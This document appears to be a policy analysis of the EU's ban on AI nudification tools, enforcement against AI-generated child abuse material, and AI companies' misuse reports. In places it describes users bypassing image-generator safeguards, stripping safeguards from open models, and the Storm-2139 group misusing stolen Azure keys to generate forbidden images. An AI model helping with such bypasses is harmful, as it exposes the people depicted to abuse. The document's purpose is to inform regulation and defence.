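Small nudification services operated for years before Grok made the problem widely known. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a typical one. A new user enters an email address, uploads an ordinary portrait and receives a realistic nude. The first few images are free, and the site doesn't check whether the person in the photo agreed.

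*UE proíbe ferramentas de IA que criam imagens íntimas falsas sem consentimento* (Pinto, 2026) reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted 181 such websites. Those with traffic data together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, according to estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb. The total probably counts a person once for each site they visited, so the number of people is lower.

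The Grok scandal united the European Parliament and the member states behind a ban while the EU was otherwise loosening its digital rules (Tech Policy Press, *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament members who led the work on it, said that the EU was now "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). However, the operators of nudification apps are difficult to find.

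### What material the ban covers

The AI Omnibus added two points to the list of banned practices in Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter CSAM.

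Under the recital on the ban's scope, "realistic" refers to how credible the person's face, voice or body is. The setting can be absurd, so a photorealistic nude of a politician on the moon would count, but a cartoon or a physically impossible body would not. The image also does not have to match what the person really looks like, which matters because a nudification app always generates the naked body it shows rather than recovering it from the photo.

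The person must be identifiable but does not have to be famous. A pupil whom classmates would recognise has the same protection as a film star. Point (ba) does not cover nude images of people who do not exist.

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the making of that particular material. Posting a holiday photo is not consent to a nude version of it. If a tool is meant for making sexual images of real people who have agreed to them, the European Union expects its provider to distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proved. An "I have permission" checkbox for the user would hardly be enough, since the person in the picture never sees it.

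Altering an existing intimate image breaches the ban only if the change exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual activity. The ban therefore allows brightening a nude photo but not removing the underwear from a lingerie photo. The recital also allows for medical imaging and apps that let shoppers try on clothes.

Point (bb) makes no exception for consent, only for cases where national law recognises a defence, for example when police investigate a crime or a company tests whether its own system can be made to produce such material.

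### Which providers and users break it

A provider breaks the ban if its system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Under the AI Act, a provider's advertising counts as evidence of that purpose, so a website's promise to "undress anyone" largely proves the violation. The authority does not have to examine how well the site's filters work.

A second test applies to general image generators and chatbots. The ban covers them only if the prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

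An inspector could check the first part with photos of adults who have consented to the test. The inspector would send the generator a few hundred requests, including euphemisms and tricks that circulate online, and count how many produce nudes. If one request in five worked, the result would clearly be reproducible. A single success after hundreds of attempts would be much weaker evidence.

According to Köver, if a general-purpose tool fails this test, only the part that generates the banned material is prohibited. A company could therefore switch off the editing of photos of real people and keep the rest of its image generator on the market.

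Köver also explains that when someone modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, the result counts as a new system and whoever made the changes is responsible for it. This is fair to the original developer, but it often moves responsibility from a company with a known address to a website owner without one.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Producing it by accident doesn't count, and neither does using a poorly protected generator for lawful work, though the generator's provider may still be in breach. A deployer who tricks a well-protected generator into making a nude of a real person does break the ban, even if the provider has done everything required.

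The ban's effect on private users is less certain. Because of the exclusion for personal use, Stanciuc (2026) goes too far in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* by writing that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. Even on the Commission's reading of that exclusion, a man who pays a few euros for a fake nude of a colleague is covered only if making the image is a crime where he lives. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who make sexual deepfakes and share them publicly, but not people who make them and keep them private.

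The European Commission published draft guidelines on how the new bans apply on the day they took effect, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft adds to the general guidelines of February 2025 and is open for comment until 8 January 2027. The final version will not be binding, but it could clarify which safeguards are enough for providers and how national authorities should treat private users.

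### How good a safeguard has to be

The amended Article 5 does not define "reasonable and adequate", although a very large fine can depend on these words. The recital's examples of safeguards include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse, and acting on reports from the public. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

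The recital sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". If users make a million attempts to undress someone, a filter that stops 99% of them lets 10,000 images through, and one that stops 99.9% lets through 1,000. A company could call either filter a success, though the people in those images could reasonably disagree. National authorities might also set different thresholds.

OpenAI and Google block requests for nudes of real people, but Köver notes that users can get around the blocks. Under a strict reading of "reliably prevent", each widely known trick might put the companies in breach, while under a lenient one they comply as long as they close each gap soon after learning of it. The requirement to correct misuse gives the lenient reading some support, because it implies that even adequate safeguards will sometimes fail.

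There are still good reasons to keep the standard flexible. People who want fake nudes keep finding new ways around filters, so a fixed list would soon be out of date, and a company could install every filter on it while its generator still produced fake nudes. The right safeguards also depend on how a company distributes its system, since it cannot close the account of someone who runs a downloaded copy.

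AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, supported the ban for similar reasons of proportionality. In its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), it asked lawmakers to design the ban so that it would not affect legitimate uses. According to Köver, the organisation also warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies.

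The Commission could keep the flexible wording and still reduce the uncertainty, for example by publishing a set of test requests and the failure rate above which it would normally investigate. Companies would train their systems on any public test, so the Commission would have to change the requests regularly and keep some of them secret.

The 181 websites are illegal in the EU under any reading of "adequate", because their purpose is to digitally undress people.

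### A smaller fine for smaller operators

For large companies, the maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As Jarovsky points out, the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies, as it does for marking breaches. Nearly every nudification service presumably falls in this group, which covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets.

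| Company | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with a turnover of €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Larger company with a turnover of €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company with a turnover of €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

The operator in the first row would lose less than one month's revenue. The EU introduced the lower cap to protect start-ups from ruinous fines, but the cap also protects a business whose only product is illegal. An authority would also have to know the operator's turnover to calculate the fine, and a hidden operator is unlikely to publish accounts.

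An order to take the tool off the market would hurt such an operator far more. If the operator ignores it and nothing else would end a serious risk, EU market surveillance law allows authorities to have content removed from a website or access to it restricted, and to ask other companies to help. They can do this without knowing who owns the site.

Some countries do not yet have an authority that could issue the order. A week before the ban took effect, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium plans to give its telecoms regulator the central role, but its parliament has not set a date to vote on the necessary law. Germany's Federal Network Agency already took on the role in the summer and, Köver writes, received more than 40 new staff positions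 for its AI work.

The European Commission states that victims can enforce the ban directly in court, as well as complain to an authority. But a lawsuit needs a defendant, and someone whose picture ended up in an anonymous app may not know whom to sue.

### What an audit of 720 politicians found

Shortly before the ban, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation measured how common sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive candid photos (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). They used Google's search tools and did not download any sexual images.

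They found results for 50 MEPs. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. One person could appear in several categories, so the numbers below add up to more than 50.

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that was still online | 8 |
| A page about the MEP with a link to an AI tool for making such images | 22 |
| Another active page, source photos or a forum request naming the MEP | 11 |
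| A search result whose content was no longer findable | 37 |
| A search result from a website that had been taken down | 26 |

These categories describe very different situations. The eight MEPs in the first row, all women, had fake sexual images of themselves online at the time. They make up about 3% of the women in the Parliament, far fewer than one in six.

Shultz and colleagues call the pages in the second row gateway sites. Such a page shows a politician's portrait, biography or social media accounts next to a link to a nudification app. It may contain no fake images, but it gives visitors a target and a tool in the same place. The ban applies to supplying or using an AI system, and someone who only links to one probably does neither. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway sites too.

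The last two rows contain leftovers. Some of the results in the fourth row may never have led to an image, because websites sometimes use a politician's name just to attract searches. The first three rows add up to 41, so at least nine of the 50 MEPs had only leftover results. The number could be as high as 28 if the same MEPs appear in more than one of the first three rows.

The headline figure therefore overstates how many MEPs had fake nudes online in September. In other ways the audit probably understates the problem, because it covered only pages that Google had indexed under an MEP's name on one of the 200 websites. It missed images that people had made in an app and shared in a private chat. For the same reason, the method would not work for most victims. A schoolgirl's classmates can share a fake nude of her without typing her full name on a public website.

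Even an old search result can harm a woman by linking her name to pornography for anyone who looks her up. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, which found that 22% of women politicians affected by digital violence had considered leaving politics altogether. That figure covers every kind of online abuse, so it does not show how much sexual deepfakes contribute.

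### CFAKE and the limits of takedowns

In June 2026, authorities seized the domain of CFAKE, a website with fake nudes of well-known people. Seizing a domain gives authorities control of the web address, so visitors can no longer reach the site there. Authorities can do this without finding the owner.

But Google still listed CFAKE pages after the seizure. In an earlier audit of national parliaments, Shultz and colleagues found 47 CFAKE pages in Google's results more than a month after the seizure. In late September, nearly four months after the seizure, searches for ten MEPs returned results from CFAKE. Searches for ten MEPs also returned results from domains that prosecutors in New York State had recently seized.

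The links no longer worked, but the titles still connected the women's names to fake pornography. A seizure also does not delete the files, so if the owner has a copy, the images can reappear at a new address and have to be found again. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines remove every result from a domain as soon as authorities seize it. This seems easy to justify, because a court or prosecutor has already dealt with the site and Google would not have to judge individual pages.

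Without a seizure, victims have to rely mostly on notices. The DSA requires hosting services, including small ones, to provide a way to report illegal content and to act on the reports. The victim must first discover the image, which may have spread by then, and must report it wherever it appears. Each copy may need a separate report. Victims can also ask Google to remove search results, but Pinto notes that this leaves the image on the original website.

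Data protection law has similar limits. Shultz and colleagues argue that sexual deepfakes of identifiable politicians and the gateway pages both clearly breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Enforcement still depends largely on victims' complaints, and the right to have results removed applies to only one person and one web address at a time. Companies outside the EU are supposed to appoint a representative inside it, but authorities can rarely force an anonymous operator to do so.

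The DSA's systemic-risk duty would take this burden off victims, but none of the 200 websites in the audit is large enough for it to apply.

Shultz and colleagues also criticise the EU for not setting a deadline for removal, while new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom give platforms 48 hours. A deadline would help with images on Instagram or X, where someone reads the reports and the company has money to lose, but it would do little about an offshore website whose operators ignore removal requests.

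### Clothoff, CrushAI and the companies around them

Attempts to reach the operators have had limited success. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Clothoff, one of the best-known nudification apps, to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority identified the operator as a company registered in the British Virgin Islands.

The authority could do this under the GDPR more than a year before the AI Act's ban, but its order covered only one country. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that Clothoff had disappeared from the two main app stores but was still available on the web and through a Telegram bot. Lawyers for a New Jersey teenager suing the company believed its operators were in Belarus. Knowing the company's name did not give the authorities a person to question or a bank account to freeze.

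In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind a group of apps called CrushAI, in Hong Kong to stop it advertising the apps on Meta's platforms. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its advertising checks and had placed new adverts on Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed the old ones. Even a complete victory would leave the apps online, although they would lose a major source of customers.

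Meta tracked down and sued the advertiser, but it had also sold the adverts. A platform that checks advertisers properly before accepting their money can prevent some of these cases without going to court in Hong Kong.

On 2 December, the Commission sent formal information requests under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they have assessed the risk that nudification apps on their services fuel gender-based violence, and how they stop users, including children, from downloading illegal ones. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people get these apps and that search engines are another.

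This approach is more promising than looking for each operator. The four services are large and easy to find, and a DSA fine could far exceed the €140,000 a small operator might face. Removing an app from both stores also makes it harder for a curious 14-year-old to find.

Clothoff's survival shows the limits of this approach. A service removed from the app stores can still take orders on its own website, as long as someone hosts the site, maintains its domain name and processes its payments. In its four requests, the Commission did not ask about hosting, domain or payment services. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require companies that provide these services to check their customers.

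## AI-generated child sexual abuse material: hotlines, platforms and police

Police had more success against the operator of a website for AI-generated CSAM than authorities have had against Clothoff. They arrested him in November 2024, and three months later police in several countries acted against his customers. The case, Operation Cumberland, shows that hidden users are much easier to pursue when police already work together across borders. Hotlines and online platforms have similar arrangements for CSAM, most of which predate generative AI.

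### Operation Cumberland

The main suspect, a Danish national, ran an online platform where he distributed AI-generated images of children. Users around the world made a symbolic payment and received a password, according to Europol, the EU's police agency, as reported in Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

Denmark led a global operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, supported by agencies in 18 other countries, according to The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests*. Most of the arrests took place on 26 February 2025. Police identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 of them, carried out 33 house searches and seized 173 electronic devices, according to Europol's results from that week, reprinted in Albanian Daily News' *25 Arrested in Global Hit Against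 AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

Information about subscribers then went to the police where they lived. Danish police alerted an Australian child protection centre, and searches in Australia led to charges against two men for possessing abuse material (Jacobs, 2025, *Operation Cumberland*). A tip from Europol led to an arrest in Banja Luka, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*.

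The 25 arrests covered about 9% of the suspects, but the final share is probably higher because Europol expected more arrests within weeks. Many countries had no law that clearly covered fully artificial images, so police could know a subscriber's name and still be unsure whether that person had committed a crime. Europol said the lack of clear laws made the case "exceptionally challenging", as BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports.

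### How a report reaches a host and the police

Suppose someone in Greece finds an abuse image on a forum whose server is in the Netherlands. They can report it to SafeLine, the Greek hotline, where an analyst assesses whether it is illegal. The analyst enters the image's web address in ICCAM, a database run by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines. The Dutch hotline sees the entry and alerts the Dutch police and the company that hosts the forum, which should then delete the image.

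According to Better Internet for Kids' *Latest hotline trends*, a hotline analyst can use ICCAM to pass on an image that is legal in the analyst's own country but illegal where the server is.

Platforms also find material themselves. American companies must report the CSAM they discover to the CyberTipline, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to police in the relevant country.

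Under the DSA, a national regulator can give "trusted flagger" status to an organisation with proven expertise, and platforms must then prioritise its notices. By March 2026, 14 INHOPE hotlines had this status, and ten of them had sent more than 15,500 notices. After SafeLine became a trusted flagger, it forwarded 180% more reports to platforms in 2025 than the year before, according to INHOPE's *SafeLine 2025 Annual Report*.

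Removal is still often slow. According to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*, hosting companies received 76% of the addresses within a day, but only 10% of removals happened that quickly and 69% took more than a week. Hotlines record these times by hand, so the real ones may be shorter. A local hotline can speed up removal considerably, which took as little as 1.4 days in places that had one and up to 41 days in places that did not.

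The EU is well placed to improve this because European authorities can reach most of the hosts, even if they never find the people who uploaded the images. The Netherlands hosted 36% of the material that the network confirmed as illegal in 2025, and Romania, Luxembourg, Bulgaria and France together hosted another 28%.

A password-protected site like the one in Operation Cumberland is harder for hotlines to reach because the public cannot see its content and subscribers have little reason to report it.

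### Why new images escape hash matching

Once an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, software calculates its hash, or fingerprint, and adds this to a list so that analysts do not have to assess every copy. Platforms can compare the hashes of uploaded pictures with the list without storing the illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, added hashes of 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

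The perceptual hashes that platforms use for this stay similar when pictures look similar, unlike the hashes in signed metadata. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest, producing a string of 64 digits.

The software compares two pictures by counting the digits that differ. A resized copy might differ from the original in three places, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. A platform that treats eight or fewer differences as a match would catch the copy. With a higher limit, it would also catch copies that had been edited more heavily, but it would flag more innocent pictures.

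A newly generated image has no hash on the list because no analyst has seen it. The same prompt can also produce a different image each time, so blocking one does not block the next. Hash matching still limits how far an image spreads after a hotline has found it. But INHOPE's *Webinar recap* reports that 28% of the content hotlines exchanged in 2025 was new and needed an analyst's review, and AI lets offenders produce new images much faster than analysts can assess them.

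Classifiers can help. These programs estimate from a picture's content whether it shows abuse, even if nobody has seen the picture before. They make more mistakes than hash matching, so people have to check the results. Brooks (2026) announced in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* that Google had built a system to identify and tag AI-generated CSAM.

Such tags could save police time. Investigators first need to know whether there is a child to rescue, and searching for a child who does not exist leaves them less time to find real victims. At a two-week Europol session in September 2026, experts from 28 countries examined photos and videos and identified 18 previously unknown victims, according to The Brussels Times' *European police identify 18 child victims of sexual abuse* (2026).

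But a wrong tag could lead police to overlook a real victim. AI-generated material can also involve real children. Internet Watch Foundation analysts found subscription services that let users generate images from models of particular children, some clearly based on known abuse victims (*AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*).

### What the statistics count

Published figures on AI-generated CSAM range from a few thousand to several hundred thousand, mostly because organisations count different things. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) covers images and videos its analysts have confirmed as realistic abuse material. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports the foundation's newest figure, which covers only still images. The German hotline FSM counts cases of "virtual" material, including manga-style drawings, according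 to heise online's *Youth Protection 2025*. The American total counts AI-linked reports to the CyberTipline, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*.

| Organisation | Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Confirmed realistic AI images | Pandey |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2025 | 8,029 | Confirmed realistic AI images and videos | Internet Watch Foundation |
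| INHOPE (28 hotlines) | First quarter of 2026 | 8,077 | Reports of computer-generated CSAM | Better Internet for Kids |
| FSM | 2025 | 2,332 | Cases of virtual material, including drawings | heise online |
| NCMEC | 2025 | More than 400,000 | Reports with some link to generative AI | EconoTimes |

The American total is the least useful for estimating how much AI-generated material exists, because one image can lead to several reports and many reports do not show how AI was involved.

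The Internet Watch Foundation's count is stricter. It counted 6,310 AI images in six months, 40% more than the 4,512 Pandey gives for all of 2025, so the monthly rate nearly tripled. The foundation's own annual data show a slightly higher 2025 total of 4,586, which would make the increase 38%. AI images were 1% of all abuse images it recorded in 2025, but 23% of them fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 15% of the others.

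The foundation probably fails to recognise some AI images. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the foundation's analysts classify material as AI-generated when they see mistakes in it or when the victim tells them. As generators improve, fewer images have visible mistakes, and analysts are more likely to count an AI image as a photograph. They used to recognise many AI images by their glossy look, but in 2025 they also saw grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photos.

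INHOPE's count of AI-generated CSAM rose by 151% in one quarter but was still only about 4% of the reports its hotlines confirmed as CSAM. Such a rise can come partly from hotlines searching more. For instance, INHOPE's total for all suspected material grew to about 4.5 times its 2024 level in 2025, reaching almost 4.8 million records, but the Bulgarian hotline processed 72% of them. The other hotlines handled about 1.3 million, not far above the whole network's 1.1 million in 2024.

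### Testing a model without committing a crime

The AI Act's ban requires providers of general image generators to have adequate safeguards against CSAM. The obvious way to test a safeguard is to try to defeat it, but a tester who succeeds creates illegal material.

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish intentional conduct only when someone commits it "without right", which leaves room for legitimate work by police and others. The ban takes the same approach. According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), this defence is limited and depends on national law, but it can cover authorised testing of AI systems.

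A company therefore cannot assume that permission in one member state protects its testers in another. Without permission, it can test indirectly, for example by checking whether a model produces adult sexual images and whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes. A model that does both may be able to combine them. Indirect tests provide weaker evidence than direct ones, especially about whether a filter would stop the combination.

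The United Kingdom plans to let designated authorities test models for this purpose. The Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the plan but points out that companies will still have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results. In the EU, a company that does no testing would at least struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

### The revised criminal law

In June 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a revision of the 2011 directive. The revision would criminalise designing, adapting or distributing an AI system intended to generate CSAM, according to Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse*. The new offences would also cover deepfake abuse material and instructions for committing such crimes. Hotlines would be clearly exempt from criminal liability, according to EUbusiness'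 *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*.

The revision would fill a gap in the AI Act, whose fines do little to deter someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home and passes it to a few acquaintances. Under the revision, a prosecutor could seek a prison sentence.

It would also reduce the differences between national laws that complicated Operation Cumberland. The 2011 directive already covers realistic images of children who do not exist, but it lets member states exempt people who make them solely for private use, if they use no real abuse material and there is no risk of the images spreading. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that AI-generated abuse imagery is still legal in some member states.

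These differences will last for some time. As of 2 December 2026, the agreement still needed formal adoption, after which governments will have three years to change their laws, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse*. If adoption comes in early 2027, some states may not have the new offences until 2030.

### The dispute over scanning private messages

EU privacy law normally prevents messaging and email services from examining users' private communications. From 2021, a temporary exception allowed them to look for CSAM voluntarily. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, and the exception expired after 3 April, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

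The member states gave final approval to a new exception on 23 July (Council of the EU's *Voting result*, 2026). It lasts until 3 April 2028 and, at the Parliament's insistence, excludes end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message (CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*). Negotiations on permanent rules continue.

The main argument for scanning is that police depend on it. The European Commission (2026) states that reports from online service providers start up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse. *Immediate restoration of child protection online is essential* (2026), by the EPP Group, the Parliament's largest political group, calls the months without the exception a "dangerous legal vacuum". The 80% figure also includes reports about material that companies find outside private messages,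 so it overstates how many investigations depend on the exception. Comparing the number of useful reports before, during and after the gap would give a better estimate.

Privacy advocates object that scanning treats everyone as a suspect. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, called voluntary scanning warrantless and "error-prone" mass surveillance, according to Euronews (2025). The digital rights group EDRi argues in *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* that the Parliament wanted to protect children without mass surveillance, and that the talks failed because governments and the Commission would not accept stronger safeguards.

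Errors are a more serious problem with some detection methods than with others. Suppose a service scans 100 million private photos, of which 1,000 are new abuse images. A classifier that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags one innocent photo in 10,000 would produce 900 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. About 92% of the alerts would be for innocent pictures, such as family beach photos, and someone might have to look at each of them.

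Hash matching is easier to defend than classifiers because it searches only for images that analysts have already confirmed as illegal. But it misses newly generated images, so generative AI increases police need for classifiers. This also strengthens the privacy objection, because classifiers expose more innocent people's photos to strangers than hash matching does.

### What other areas can copy

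Cooperation against CSAM works relatively well partly because the core material is illegal in almost every country. An analyst can also usually recognise it from the picture alone, since a child cannot consent. For a sexual deepfake of an adult, the analyst would have to know whether the person agreed to it, and for an investment advert, whether the offer is genuine.

For intimate images, the person depicted can resolve the problem of consent by requesting the hash matching. Report Remove, a British service, lets children have intimate images of themselves blocked, and StopNCII does much the same for adults. Both depend on the victim knowing about the image, and a nudification app can make a new image that doesn't match the existing hash.

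The trusted flagger system is the easiest part to copy, because the DSA allows trusted flaggers for every kind of illegal content. A consumer organisation could become one to report scam adverts, for example. Scanning private messages is the hardest part to extend, because it is already controversial even when it targets one of the most serious crimes.

Hotlines also depend on someone seeing the harmful content. When criminals use a chatbot to write malware, there may be no public image or post to report, only the AI company's account records.

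## Storm-2139: criminal use of a lawful AI service

Microsoft holds account records of this kind for Azure OpenAI, a cloud service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. In December 2024 it used what it knew to sue a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group entered the service with other customers' credentials, resold the access and made thousands of harmful images. Almost everything known about the case comes from Microsoft, and these are allegations rather than court findings.

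### Stolen keys

A business that uses Azure OpenAI receives an API key, a secret code its software sends with each request to identify the customer. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that Storm-2139 collected credentials customers had left exposed publicly online. The group then sold access to others, with instructions for making content that Microsoft forbids, such as sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

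Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; resellers, who adapted them and often sold different tiers of access; and users, who made the images. Microsoft calls the resellers "providers", but not in the AI Act's sense. Some of the tools also worked with Google's cloud and other companies' AI services.

The theft bypassed Microsoft's checks on new customers. Azure customers must give their real name, location and contact details, and only those who meet Microsoft's criteria can use Azure OpenAI. But a request with a stolen key appears to come from a customer who has passed these checks. Banning that customer would punish the victim of the theft, so Microsoft has to detect the misuse and cancel the key.

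### A lawsuit against people without names

Microsoft filed the suit in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, as Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records. It did not yet know who the ten defendants were, so it sued them as "John Does", which US procedure allows, with the option of identifying them later. Its claims rest on laws against computer intrusion, circumvention of copyright protection, trademark abuse and organised crime, and on Virginia state law.

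Most of the suspects lived outside the United States, so Microsoft tied the case to Virginia through the web addresses and servers they used. The group had used one .org and one .net address, and the organisations that manage all such addresses are based in Virginia. The images also passed through an Amazon server in the state. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The seizure would have been much harder if the group had relied on addresses and servers in a country that ignores American courts.

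When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group began speculating about who the John Does were. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft sees this as evidence that the lawsuit was a strong deterrent. These reactions show that the seizure alarmed members and produced leads, but not how many members stopped misusing the service.

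In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, while keeping the right to sue again.

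The complaint places one unnamed suspect in Austria and links that person to a website in the group's infrastructure. It places another user in Denmark, who allegedly accessed the service unlawfully but does not seem to have made any forbidden images. Microsoft's chart of the network also shows users in the Netherlands and Switzerland.

Microsoft said, and CyberScoop also reported, that it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad. There is no public sign of an arrest or a judgment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases through June 2026, credits the seizure with cutting off the group's revenue and gives no later outcome. Police often keep investigations secret, so the lack of public results is only weak evidence that they did nothing.

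Two other cases on the list, both against services that sold kits for stealing passwords through fake sign-in pages, led to arrests or prison sentences. Microsoft seized 240 web addresses from Fake ONNX in November 2024. Fifteen months later, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. In the RaccoonO365 case, arrests in Nigeria followed about three months after the seizure. A civil suit can therefore lead to criminal punishment, but only if police where the suspects live take up the case.

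### What an AI company can see

Azure OpenAI's monitoring software classifies requests and results by type and severity of harm, and tracks patterns over time, such as how often a customer's requests produce harmful content. If a hotel chain's key suddenly triggers the sexual-content filter hundreds of times a day, a thief or a careless employee is probably using it. But approved customers with confidential data can have the monitoring modified, and a thief using one of their keys might be harder to notice.

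A company can also link accounts that look unrelated, for example by finding shared payment details or nearly identical requests. In one case, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a campaign to copy the model behind ChatGPT by collecting its answers, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). A market surveillance authority can't observe a service's users this closely. It can demand documents from the company, but by the time it knows what to ask for, the users may have left.

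Companies can also warn one another, which matters because each sees only part of a crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the first lead. OpenAI found that the scammers were using ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages and forge documents. It banned the accounts, then passed further information to other companies and the authorities.

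OpenAI also found signs that some of the scammers were victims of trafficking, including records of workers' debts and conversations about escape attempts. The scammers' messages suggested hundreds of targets and individual losses of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses because it could not see the victims' bank accounts.

### What the threat reports disclose

Several AI companies now publish reports on the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations involved hacking, political influence, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and attempts to copy Anthropic's models.

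A group that Anthropic associates with Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group automated much of the work, including rebuilding its malware whenever security software recognised it. Criminals with suspected ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters, like Storm-2139, used other people's AI keys. They stole the keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

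Many of OpenAI's recent cases concern covert political influence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI closed accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America that employed local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

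Microsoft's security researchers also study attacks on other companies' computers. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes how AI sped up break-ins to servers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on gateways, the software through which many companies send requests to AI services. The attackers stole credentials, and Storm-2139's business was also built on stolen credentials.

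European police took part in some of Microsoft's cases. In January 2026 the company worked with Europol and with police in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to shut down RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters. Its customers used generative AI to choose targets and impersonate people. Microsoft links the service to about $70 million in reported losses in the United States alone.

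These reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse occur, but not of how common they are. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. That number could rise because of more crime, better detection or a decision to publish more. A "network" can also range from a handful of accounts to 15,000.

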